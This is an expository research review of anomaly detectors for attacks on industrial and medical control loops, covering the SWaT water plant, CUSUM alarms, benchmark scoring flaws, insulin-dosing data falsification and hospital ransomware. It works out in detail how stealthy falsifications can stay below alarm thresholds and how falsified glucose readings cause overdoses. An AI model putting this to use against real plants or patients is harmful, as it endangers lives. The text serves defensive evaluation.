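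In one attack, the team tried to overflow the raw water tank. They switched off the pump that empties it and held the level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes so that the controller would not close the inlet. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. In another attack, the team raised the level reading of a later tank to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded by pumping water out, and the real level fell below the low mark. A longer attack would have emptied the tank and could have damaged the pump.

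Both attacks needed time to become dangerous because water takes time to move. Wolsing notes that an attack that forced the inlet valve open also had to hold it open for a while before the tank would overflow. In a process like this, harm often takes several minutes, so a detector that raises an alarm early gives staff some time to act.

### Comparing each reading with a prediction

For a tank, the prediction comes from conservation of mass:

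*h*(*k*+1) = *h*(*k*) + (*Q*in − *Q*out) / *A*

Here *h*(*k*) is the water level at second *k*, *Q*in and *Q*out are the volumes that flow in and out during that second, and *A* is the area of the tank's base. SWaT's valves and pumps are either on or off, so the software can calculate the flows from the controller's commands. The residual is the difference between the predicted and reported levels.

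Few processes are this simple. When SWaT's dosing pump adds acid, the water's acidity changes after a delay and nonlinearly, so engineers have to fit a model to recorded behaviour. Neural networks apply the same idea to the whole plant. GDN, for example, learns which sensors are related and predicts each one from the recent values of the others. TranAD uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to reconstruct the sensor readings.

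Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The simplest alarm goes off when a single residual exceeds a threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) found that the vast majority of earlier detectors worked this way. The team tested this design on SWaT's acidity control, where the controller starts the acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. In one attack they falsified the pH reading, and in another they made the pump ignore the "off" command while reporting that it was off. The single-residual alarm detected the first attack but missed the second. An alarm that added up residuals over time detected both, at the same false alarm rate.

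### The cumulative-sum alarm

The alarm that caught both attacks keeps a running total, *S*, which starts at zero. Each second the software updates it:

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |residual| − *d*)

The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold *T*, and *S* then restarts from zero. Engineers set the allowance *d* a little above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up and *S* keeps falling back to zero. If the residual stays above *d*, even slightly, *S* climbs until the alarm goes off.

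If an attack produces a constant residual *r* larger than *d*, the alarm goes off after about *T*/(*r* − *d*) seconds. With *d* = 0.5 mm per second and *T* = 10 mm, a residual of 1.5 mm per second sets off the alarm after about 10 seconds. A residual of 0.6 mm per second takes about 100 seconds, by which time the falsified reading has drifted about 60 mm from the real level. A constant residual of 0.5 mm per second never sets off the alarm.

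### How far an attacker can go without an alarm

Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over a sensor and knows the model, the allowance and the threshold. The attacker wants the reported level to lag as far as possible behind the real one, so that the controller keeps the inlet open.

Suppose the software predicts one step ahead from the last reported reading. In the first second, the attacker can falsify the reading by *T* + *d*, or 10.5 mm. This brings *S* to 10 mm, which is not above the threshold. From then on, the attacker can add 0.5 mm a second, because the allowance cancels it and *S* stays at 10 mm. After 1,000 seconds, the gap between the real and the reported level is 10.5 + 999 × 0.5 = 510 mm.

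The general formula for *n* seconds is *T* + *n·d*. In SWaT's tank, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 800 mm, and water spills at 1,100 mm, so an undetected gap of 300 mm between the reported and true levels is enough to cause an overflow. The table shows what different settings allow.

| Alarm | Hidden gap after 1,000 seconds | Time to hide 300 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, *d* = 0.5 mm, *T* = 10 mm | 510 mm | 580 seconds |
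| Cumulative sum, *d* = 0.25 mm, *T* = 10 mm | 260 mm | 1,160 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, *d* = 0.5 mm, *T* = 20 mm | 520 mm | 560 seconds |
| Single reading, threshold 3 mm | 3,000 mm | 100 seconds |

These are upper limits, since the real level can't rise faster than the inlet fills the tank. The single-reading alarm does so badly because its threshold must exceed the largest ordinary residuals, and the attacker can use that whole margin every second. The allowance *d* only has to exceed the average residual.

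Halving *d* roughly halves the hidden gap but causes more false alarms. If the residual averages 0.3 mm in normal operation, an allowance *d* of 0.5 mm makes *S* fall by 0.2 mm a second on average. An allowance of 0.25 mm makes *S* rise by 0.05 mm a second, so it passes 10 mm about every 200 seconds without any attack. Raising *T* to compensate adds little to the gap a patient attacker can hide, because *T* enters the formula only once, but it delays the alarm for every cruder attack.

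Urbina and colleagues use this trade-off to measure a detector's quality. They plot the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. Each threshold gives one point, and a better detector has a lower curve. They prefer the time between false alarms to the false alarm rate because operators can judge it directly. A detector that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so a seemingly low false alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about 86 false alarms a day.

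They applied the measure to SWaT's tank, using 20 hidden attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-reading alarm, a hidden attack could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. With the cumulative sum, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented the spill. That rate is rough because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours. It also covers only one tank. If fifty signals each had an alarm with the same rate, operators would get a false alarm about every three and a half minutes.

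The result also depends on the model. Urbina and colleagues set *d* at 0.002, apparently in metres. With that setting, a model that reset its estimate to each reported reading would let an attacker hide a 300 mm change in water level in two and a half minutes. Their model presumably moved its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading, which slows the drift because the estimate still depends partly on the predicted level.

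In the acidity stage, the attacker aimed to push the pH below 5, where the water damages the membranes and pipes. A hidden attack did this in less than three minutes when the detector used a simple linear model, and in more than five when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. The attack could eventually succeed against every model, but a better one gave staff or another safeguard more time to catch the problem. Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic at a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers. There too, the cumulative sum limited hidden changes better than the single-reading alarm, and a model using two closely related signals did better than one using a single signal.

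An attacker who controls every sensor and every pump can defeat all of this by reporting exactly the readings the model predicts. The residual then stays near zero whatever happens in the plant.

### Why F1 does not measure this

Suppose two SWaT operators use the same tank model, one with *d* = 0.5 mm and the other with *d* = 0.25 mm, and the tank's readings are steady enough that neither gets false alarms. If both detectors catch the same seconds of the same recorded attacks, their F1 scores are identical. But an attacker working slowly over 1,000 seconds could flood the tank undetected only if the operator used the first detector.

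F1 combines detection rate and precision, neither of which includes a physical quantity. It is also computed on a fixed set of recorded attacks, whereas an attacker who knows the threshold will choose an attack that stays below it. Urbina and colleagues point out that the detection rate against such an attacker is zero at every threshold. F1 is therefore zero for good and bad detectors alike. The cost formula of Howe and colleagues has the same problem, because it depends on the share of attacks that the detector misses.

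The deviation measure is laborious to apply, because someone has to decide which physical variable matters and work out the worst hidden attack on it, then repeat this for each part of the plant. It also assumes an unusually well-informed attacker. F1 is still useful for comparing how detectors handle clumsier attacks, if researchers calculate it sensibly.

### One flagged second can count as a whole attack

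Researchers usually calculate F1 on SWaT by treating each second as one item. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on recovering controller logic from data, reports that the attack period contains 449,919 seconds, of which about 12.14 percent belong to attacks. Scoring by the second gives a one-hour attack as much weight as 60 one-minute attacks. It can also penalise correct alarms. Wolsing shows that the tank's level stayed too high for a while after an attack that overfilled it had ended, and an alarm during that time counts as false.

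Many researchers therefore adopted a correction called point adjustment. If the detector flags any second of an attack, the scorer marks every second of that attack as detected. They do this because one alert during an attack may be enough for staff to react, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains. In that paper's example, the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the detector's output.

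The adjustment can give high scores to random alarms. A detector that ignores the plant and flags one second in a hundred at random has a 99.8 percent chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack, so after adjustment it counts as detecting nearly everything. It also flags 1 percent of the harmless seconds. With SWaT's share of attacks, its precision is about 93 percent and its F1 about 0.96. Without the adjustment, its F1 is about 0.02. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that random scores could match the best published detectors when adjusted. It also found that, without the adjustment, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods.

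Under point adjustment, an alarm in the last second of an attack also earns the same credit as one in the first, although by then the tank may have overflowed. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes several fixes. Some researchers count an attack as detected only if the alarm comes within its first few time steps, and others give credit only for the part of the attack after the first alarm. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) reduces the credit as the detection delay grows. In its comparison, Anomaly Transformer scored highest on every data set, including SWaT, under ordinary point adjustment, but had most of the lowest scores once late alarms earned less credit.

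### SWaT detectors under stricter scoring

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, rescored well-known detectors on SWaT in three ways. The score in the last column is based on whole intervals instead of seconds, and is lower when a detector breaks one attack into many short alarms. PCA error, a decades-old linear method, describes each set of readings as a mixture of 30 typical patterns and scores the part that the mixture doesn't account for. The range check flags any reading below the lowest or above the highest value seen in training.

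| Method | F1 with point adjustment | Plain F1 | F1 by interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| PCA error | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| Range check | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.230 |

Random guessing scores highest under point adjustment. Its plain F1 is 0.218, the same as flagging every reading, and MERLIN does no better. Sarfraz and colleagues describe the random detector as flagging half of all readings, which would give an adjusted F1 of about 0.36. The higher reported figure presumably comes from choosing the best threshold for random scores. PCA error beats every neural detector they took from the literature on both stricter scores. They also trained a linear model to imitate GDN and TranAD, and its plain F1 was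 within 0.002 of the originals, so very little of what the larger networks learned about the plant helped to find these attacks.

Even the plain F1 scores are optimistic, because Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing each threshold to get the best score on the test data. An operator can't do that without knowing when the attacks happened.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a threshold that an operator could set. They put the prediction errors of five detectors on a common scale and set each threshold so that only 1 percent of the harmless training data exceeded it. The detectors should then have flagged about 1 percent of the harmless seconds in SWaT's attack period. GDN, TranAD and two others flagged between 78 and 80 percent, while GeCo, the best detector in Wolsing's comparison, flagged 1.3 percent. Even if GDN had also caught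 every second of every attack, its F1 would be only about 0.26, compared with the 0.810 that Sarfraz and colleagues got with the best threshold and GDN's own scoring.

The plant had evidently changed between the training week and the attack days, although Shi and colleagues could not identify the physical cause. This change probably also explains the range check's poor result. Wolsing's MinMax, which doubles the range, raised few false alarms on the same plant. The wider margin allows for ordinary change, but it also lets an attacker push readings further from normal without being detected.

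Some researchers doubt that SWaT should still be a benchmark. Sarfraz and colleagues call it flawed and unreliable, citing the data-mining researcher Eamonn Keogh. The later recordings that iTrust has published can't easily replace it, because the two from 2019 contain only six attacks each and those from 2017, 2020 and 2023 contain none.

The newer scoring rules can also mislead. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on six other benchmarks. None was easy to fool when the random detector had a single try. When Lyu reported the best of several tries, some quickly became easy to fool, including affiliation-F1, which did so on a quarter of the data series after three tries. Measures based on precision and recall were much harder to fool, so Lyu recommends those and asks researchers to report how many runs they made.

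### Learned process models in 2025 and 2026

Shi and colleagues tested updating detectors' models of normal operation as a plant changes. They refitted each detector every hour to 12 hours of recent data, pausing when alarms were frequent. They measured AUC, the chance that a random attack second gets a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On SWaT, the update improved only one of the five detectors, from 0.848 to 0.921, while GeCo fell from 0.887 to 0.518. A long attack can enter the recent data and be learned as normal, a long-standing concern with self-updating detectors. On data from WADI, the water distribution testbed, the same update raised the AUC of three of the five detectors by 0.2 to 0.34.

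Shi and colleagues then updated a detector only when its scores stayed high through most of the recording. The average AUC over three plants was 0.809 with this rule, compared with 0.751 when they updated no detectors and 0.759 when they updated all of them. The rule needs no attack labels, but it requires the whole recording, so an operator could not use it in this form on a live plant.

Other recent work has dropped point adjustment. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector that looks for changes in the rhythm of the signals, sets its threshold from harmless data alone. However, its test set combines 2,080 harmless windows with 546 attack windows, so attacks make up 21 percent of it, compared with 12 percent of the real recording, which raises F1.

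Much of the work since 2024 is on explaining alarms. On SWaT, an operator told only that "the plant looks abnormal" has 51 signals to check and may have a few minutes before something overflows. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts Shapley values, which also underlie the SHAP analysis of port numbers, to detectors that read time series. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses the weights its network gives each sensor as the explanation. People can read GeCo's process models, so the explanation is part of the detector.

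Researchers at the University of Bristol combined two detectors and added separate explanation tools, according to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*. ECOD, a statistical detector, found more attacks but raised more false alarms. DeepSVDD, a neural network, was more precise and found some attacks that ECOD missed. Together they flagged 40 of the 41 attacks. Combining the detectors also combines their false alarms, and the article doesn't report how many there were. An explanation can help an operator dismiss a false alarm faster, but it can't help with an attack that triggers no alarm.

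### Physical safeguards when the detector misses

Most plants have barriers that work without recognising an attack. An interlock is a fixed rule that forces or blocks an action under a set condition. For example, a float switch closes a tank's inlet when the water lifts it. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring. An overflow pipe carries water away once the level reaches its mouth.

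The harm from a hidden deviation depends on these safeguards. SWaT's rule of closing the inlet at 800 mm gives no protection against a falsified level reading, because it uses that same reading. A separate float switch at 900 mm, wired straight to the inlet valve, would stop the water 200 mm below the rim whatever the sensor reading. The attacker in the worked example could then in theory hide a deviation of 510 mm but raise the water only 100 mm above its normal maximum. SWaT has a drainage system that lets researchers overflow the tank on purpose, so an overflow there mostly wastes water. An overflow pipe on an acid tank needs a safe place to empty into.

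Safeguards can also fail along with the control system, because an attacker who takes over a controller or sensor can disable any interlock that depends on it. Keeping safety equipment separate helps, but in the Triton case intruders attacked a plant's safety controllers directly. Even when a safeguard works as intended, the attacker may achieve part of their aim, since closing an inlet or shutting down a pump can stop production.

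Automatic responses to alarms need the same scrutiny. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which an alarm made the controller ignore its sensors and estimate the state of the plant from its own commands. The researchers tested whether a false alarm could ever push the process into an unsafe state under that design.

Each safeguard also protects only the quantity it responds to. A float switch and a relief valve would not act if SWaT's water turned acidic, because the level and pressure would be normal. To stop that, the plant would need a second pH meter, out of the attacker's reach, that could cut power to the dosing pump.

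## Falsified readings in an insulin dosing system

An automated insulin system is a control loop much like SWaT's, except that excess insulin cannot be removed from the body the way an overflow pipe can remove excess water from a tank. A patient who has had too much must notice in time and eat sugar.

### The loop and the attack

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An automated dosing system has three parts, according to *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026): a continuous glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump. The sensor sits just under the skin, takes a reading every one to five minutes and sends it by radio to a phone or the pump. The algorithm calculates a dose, the pump delivers it under the skin, and later readings show the effect. Patients usually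 still have to tell the system when they eat.

In a false data injection attack, someone changes only the glucose readings on their way to the dosing algorithm. The algorithm still works correctly, but it calculates the dose from a false reading. The attacker might get in through the sensor, the Bluetooth link, the phone or a home router. Bluetooth can authenticate the connected devices and encrypt their messages, but both features are optional, according to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*.

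A detector that watches network flows has little evidence of a falsified reading, because the message carrying it can be the usual size and pass between the usual devices at the usual time.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong dose

Suppose a patient's true glucose is 130 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. The simplest dosing rule is

dose = (reported glucose − target) / 50

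With the true reading of 130, the system gives (130 − 110) / 50 = 0.4 units, and glucose settles at 110. If an attacker changes the reading to 180, the system gives (180 − 110) / 50 = 1.4 units. Glucose then falls by 70 and settles near 60, below the usual threshold of 70 for low blood sugar.

If the attacker keeps adding 50 mg/dL to every reading, the algorithm steers the reported value to 110 and so holds the true value at 60. A reading frozen at 180 is worse, because it does not fall after a dose and the system keeps giving insulin. Most dosing programs subtract insulin that is still active from earlier doses, which delays the next dose but does not prevent it. Each further dose of 1.4 units would lower glucose by another 70.

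### How quickly each error does harm

Rapid-acting insulin, which pumps use, starts to work about 15 minutes after delivery. Its effect peaks after one to two hours and lasts three to five hours, with a small remaining effect after that. Open-source dosing programs often model this effect with a curve that peaks at 75 minutes and ends at six hours. On that curve, a dose has had 22 percent of its effect after one hour, 55 percent after two, 79 percent after three and 93 percent after four.

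The same curve shows what happens when a false alarm makes the system stop all insulin. Pumps normally deliver a small background supply throughout the day. Once that supply stops, the share of its effect that remains after a given time equals the share of a single dose not yet used up after the same time, which is 45 percent after two hours and 7 percent after four. The table assumes a background rate of one unit an hour, which exactly balances the glucose the patient's body releases, and leaves out meals and exercise.

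| Time | Missed falsification, 1.4 units given (mg/dL) | False alarm, all insulin stopped (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 130 |
| 1 hour | 115 | 134 |
| 2 hours | 91 | 154 |
| 3 hours | 75 | 188 |
| 4 hours | 65 | 231 |
| 6 hours | 60 | 329 |

The falsification the detector missed takes about three hours and 25 minutes to push glucose below 70 mg/dL. If the attacker instead reports 300, the system gives 3.8 units of insulin, and glucose falls below 70 after about an hour and a quarter. About 15 minutes later it falls below 54, a level doctors treat as serious. Real systems cap automatic doses and spread them out, so this second case is close to a worst case. Low blood sugar can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, and a sleeping patient may not notice the early signs.

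The false alarm has almost no effect in the first hour. But pump users have no long-acting insulin in reserve. Without insulin, the body starts to burn fat, and the acid by-products build up in the blood. This condition, ketoacidosis, can develop within several hours and can be fatal.

*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites a recall of glucose sensors from one production line that read too low. Patients had high glucose for days without knowing it, and the reports listed 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. The cause was a manufacturing fault, but an attacker who lowered the readings would have the same effect on a dosing algorithm.

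### A bench test on a commercial sensor

Bird and colleagues also attacked a commercial glucose sensor on a laboratory bench. Two pumps mixed glucose solution to match a simulated patient's blood sugar and ran it past the sensor. The readings went through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source dosing program, and the simulated patient responded to the doses.

The attack used a custom phone app to overwrite the readings stored on the sensor with higher ones. The average gap between the reading and the simulated patient's glucose rose from 3.6 to 18.8 percent, and OpenAPS increased its insulin doses. The readings jumped when the attack sometimes lapsed briefly and the sensor reported the true value. Sensors of this kind normally shut down when readings look abnormal or change too fast, but this one kept running.

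The test covered one simulated adult, one meal and three repeats, so it gives little evidence of how often such an attack would work or how badly it would hurt a person. But it shows that a product's built-in checks can miss the attack. Encrypting the radio link might not have helped either, because the app changed the value before the sensor sent it.

### The count of 11 devices in 15

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, report that 11 of 15 medical devices that use machine learning were susceptible to false data injection. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death.

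This was a desk study, and the team attacked none of the devices. They identified each device's learning method from public documents, looked for published attacks on that method, and searched for known security flaws in the equipment that feeds it data. They had to guess the method for seven of the 15 devices because the manufacturers had not disclosed it. They chose the devices by hand from more than 1,000 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised, so the result does not mean 73 percent of such devices are vulnerable.

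The count also depends on which components the researchers check. An overlapping team's earlier survey of 20 devices, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024), found no known flaw in the glucose sensors that work with d-Nav, a program that calculates insulin doses. The 2025 table lists d-Nav with flaws in Android, the phone's operating system. The earlier survey also warns that a published attack on a learning method does not show that a particular product is vulnerable.

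d-Nav is the device that Mitra and colleagues work through. It can run on a phone or on a cloud server, and it takes glucose readings that the patient types in or that a meter sends. In their scenario, the patient's Wi-Fi router has a known flaw that nobody has patched. The attacker breaks into the home network, intercepts readings on their way to the cloud and learns enough about the patient to choose a convincing false value. The model predicts high glucose, d-Nav recommends too much insulin, and the patient or a pump delivers it.

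A language model wrote the nine steps of this attack from a description of the system and the flaw, and nobody carried them out. The method produces such steps whether or not the device already has a safeguard against them, so the manufacturer has to remove the ones it has dealt with. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated more of the process and ran it on five devices, including d-Nav. Only 63.2 percent of the security flaws their tool retrieved were relevant. These tools can give a designer a useful list of things to check, but their output is weak evidence about the risk to any one patient.

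The attack does not require machine learning. Mitra and colleagues note that the automated insulin pumps on the market in 2025 did not use it, and the dosing rule in the worked example is a subtraction and a division. A learned model can add to the problem by being hard to check. Elnawawy and colleagues altered the sensor readings in the records of six real patients and fed them to a neural network that predicts glucose. In some cases, every normal reading led to a diagnosis of high glucose. This is unsurprising, because the attack replaced the readings with values of at least 125 or 180, and a network that predicted high glucose from them was working correctly.

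### No recorded attack on a patient

No attack of this kind on a patient has been publicly confirmed. Klonoff (2020), in *Cybersecurity of Wearable Diabetes Devices and Hospital Diabetes Devices*, wrote that nobody had reported harm to a patient from a security breach of a diabetes device. Bird and colleagues (2026) cite only laboratory demonstrations and public warnings as evidence.

Mitra and colleagues found that a security flaw in remote controllers for insulin pumps led to a recall in the FDA's highest risk class, which affected more than 90,000 users. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings a nearby stranger might have been able to change wirelessly.

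Investigators might not recognise an attack if one happened, because a falsified reading looks like one from a faulty sensor, and faulty readings are common. Mitra and colleagues counted more than 1,460 adverse event reports between 2015 and 2024 for devices with machine learning. About 61 percent concerned poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed findings. The reports describe what went wrong with a device but seldom establish why.

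Even so, attacks must be extremely rare, so nearly every alarm from a detector in an insulin system will come from a displaced sensor, an unannounced meal or a hard run.

### Detectors based on physiological signals

The residual check that engineers use on a tank is harder to apply to a patient, because the body is much less predictable. Even without an attack, the network that Elnawawy and colleagues targeted is typically off by 18 mg/dL when it predicts half an hour ahead and by 32 mg/dL an hour ahead.

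The following rough calculation assumes that the half-hour errors follow a bell curve and that the sensor reports every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An alarm threshold of twice the typical error, about 36 mg/dL, would catch a sudden false rise of 50 mg/dL about 77 percent of the time and raise 13 false alarms a day. A threshold of three times the typical error would raise fewer than one false alarm a day but catch the false rise only 40 percent of the time.

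A check on the rate of change is better at catching a sudden attack, because glucose rarely moves 50 mg/dL in five minutes. An attacker can avoid both checks by changing the readings slowly, as in the water tank, for example by adding 1 mg/dL a minute for 50 minutes.

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, tested learned detectors on the glucose records of 12 real patients and on two large sets of intensive-care data, with simulated attacks added. They found that detectors can protect some patients better than others. One patient's glucose often exceeded 130 without any attack, so a detector trained on all patients missed many of that patient's false high readings because they looked normal. The team then trained the detectors only on patients with steadier records and added examples of attacks. Among the patients who were easier to attack, average recall rose from 0.65 to 0.71.

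So the detectors still missed more than a quarter of the falsified readings, from attackers who did not know that a detector existed. The study reports precision instead of a false alarm rate, and the results vary widely. In one set of tests, a neural network had a precision of 0.9996, while the precision of a simpler method, which compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, fell from 0.60 to 0.39 after the new training. All these precision figures would be far lower if attacks were as rare in the tests as they are in practice.

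Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026), in *DSTAN-Med*, trained a neural network to look for readings inconsistent with those from other sensors or with the same sensor's recent readings, and added a rule about what is physically plausible. They used real recordings from two intensive-care databases and from 15 healthy volunteers wearing sensors. None of the recordings included glucose. The attacks were synthetic (sudden spikes, frozen values, slow drifts and constant offsets), because no public data set contains real ones. The table gives the results for the smallest falsifications.

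| Recordings | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside vital signs, 3,643 records | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| Intensive-care waveforms, 22,317 records | 72.5% | 86.8% |
| Wearable sensors, 15 volunteers | 68.2% | 84.4% |

Hasan and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate, and one can be calculated from precision only if the share of attacks is known. An attack has a 5 percent chance of starting at any given step, the small attacks last up to ten steps, and a window of 15 steps counts as an attack if any step in it does. By that procedure about 63 percent of the test windows would contain an attack, and the false alarm rate on the bedside records would be about 18 percent. If 5 percent of the windows contained an attack, the rate would be about 0.55 percent. If the detector checked a patient's readings every five minutes, these rates would mean 51 or 1.6 false alarms a day.

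The plausibility rule cancels an alarm if every reading lies within set limits, such as a heart rate between 20 and 300, and no reading has changed too fast. The rule raised precision by about four percentage points. But a careful attacker would send plausible values, and Hasan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plausible ranges. They argue that this attacker could not also respect the limits on change and still deceive the clinicians. For glucose this is doubtful, because 180 is an ordinary reading after a meal and an attacker could reach it by changing the readings slowly.

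Their test of the rule is also hard to interpret. The detection rate was 88.4 percent without the rule and 88.6 percent with it, although a rule that can only cancel alarms cannot increase the number of attacks detected. The small difference may come from comparing separate training runs, so the test is not good evidence that the rule causes no missed attacks.

A monitor can also check the dose instead of the reading. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built one that compares each pump command with the patient's glucose, its trend and the insulin still active. For example, it flags an increase in insulin when glucose is low and falling and plenty of insulin is still active. They tested it on 20 simulated patients with faults inserted into the controller. The monitor can catch a tampered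 dosing program. It would not catch the falsified 180, because Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are sound, and 1.4 units is the right dose for someone at 180.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

A reading of 180 has triggered an alarm. Either an attacker has altered the reading and the true glucose is 130, or the alarm is wrong and the true glucose is 180. The table compares four responses for the same patient as before. It gives the level at which glucose settles, or the level after four hours if all insulin stops.

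| Response | Attack, true glucose 130 | False alarm, true glucose 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm, give 1.4 units | 60 | 110 |
| Limit the correction to 0.5 units | 105 | 155 |
| Give the background rate only | 130 | 180 |
| Stop all insulin | 231 | 281 |

Limiting the dose is acceptable in both cases, because at worst the patient's blood glucose ends up somewhat high, and there is time to find out which reading is true. The patient can check with a finger-stick test on a separate meter. This serves the same purpose as the second pH meter in the water plant, provided that the patient reads the result on the meter's own screen, since the same attacker may intercept a value sent to the phone by Bluetooth.

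The limit should apply only to the part of the dose that depends on the sensor. Patients enter the carbohydrates in a meal themselves, and a 60-gram meal might need six units. Limiting the whole dose to 0.5 units would cause the high glucose that the system is meant to prevent.

Cutting the connection, the obvious response for a network security tool, also stops the false readings, but what happens next depends on the pump. Some pumps return to a preset background rate, which is safe for a while. If a pump stops instead, the patient is in the situation described in the bottom row of the table. In either case, the patient loses the sensor's low-glucose warning, possibly after an excessive dose, and still doesn't know their true glucose level. A blocking device on a hospital network usually can't identify which kind of pump it has disconnected.

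Many patients would put up with being asked for a finger-stick once or twice a day, but 51 requests a day would lead them to switch the detector off. At night a request may go unanswered, so the system has to keep the limit in place and sound louder alarms if glucose seems to be moving towards a dangerous level.

More forceful automatic corrections can hurt the patient directly. When the monitor that Zhou and colleagues built predicted too much insulin, it stopped delivery, and when it predicted too little, it triggered a fixed maximum dose. It prevented 54 percent of the hazards in simulation. They also counted the new hazards from needless corrections, since a false prediction of too little insulin would make the monitor trigger an overdose.

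## Hospital ransomware and the Triton plant shutdown: intrusions noticed late

Intruders have repeatedly disrupted hospitals and, less often, industrial plants, though nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that changed a patient's insulin dose. In many of these disruptions, the intruders were inside the network for days or months before anyone understood what was happening. The cases show the harm a late alarm can cause, but they can't be used to estimate a detector's error rate, because none of the public accounts describes a learned detector that was running during the attack and missed it.

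### Deaths among patients already in hospital

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers, usually by encrypting the files, so that the attackers can demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the largest study of ransomware's effect on patients, links a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. According to the published abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent among patients who were already there when an attack began. Patient numbers fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

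In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describe the method. Their data cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They compared patients who were in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. That comparison alone would mislead, because people who are in hospital on any given day are more likely to be on a long stay, and so to be seriously ill. The team therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracted:

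effect = (death rate on the day − death rate before, attacked hospitals) − (death rate on the day − death rate before, other hospitals)

The estimated increase in the death rate depended on which hospitals were used for comparison. Compared with hospitals elsewhere in the same state, the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points from a base of about 3.7 percent, though the evidence for this increase was fairly weak (P = 0.07). Compared with hospitals that were themselves attacked more than five weeks later, it rose by 1.2 points from about 3.3 percent. The published range is close to this second result.

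Other results in the draft support the view that the attacks caused the deaths. The increase in death rates was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. Leaving out the two biggest attacks made little difference, and death rates had not been rising in the weeks before the attacks.

However, the team found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. This measure seems to include deaths in hospital as well as after discharge. If so, some of the additional patients who died in hospital may otherwise have died at home a little later. A real increase of about one point may also have gone undetected because the 30-day rate is higher and varies more.

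SecureWorld (2024), a security news site, reports that hospital ransomware attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Dividing 42 by 0.77 percent and 67 by 1.2 percent gives about 5,500 patients in both cases, or 34 per attacked hospital, a believable number of Medicare patients to find there on one day. The total leaves out patients with other insurance or none.

### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

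A hospital hit by ransomware often sends ambulances elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in almost all the displaced emergency patients, and that deaths among the nearby hospitals' own patients did not rise.

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments before, during and after an attack on a neighboring health system. Ambulance arrivals rose from 1,741 in the four weeks before the attack to 2,354 in the four weeks after it began. The median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, presumably because ambulances brought in patients who would normally have gone to the other hospitals. The study measured crowding and delay,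 and it had no comparison group in another city.

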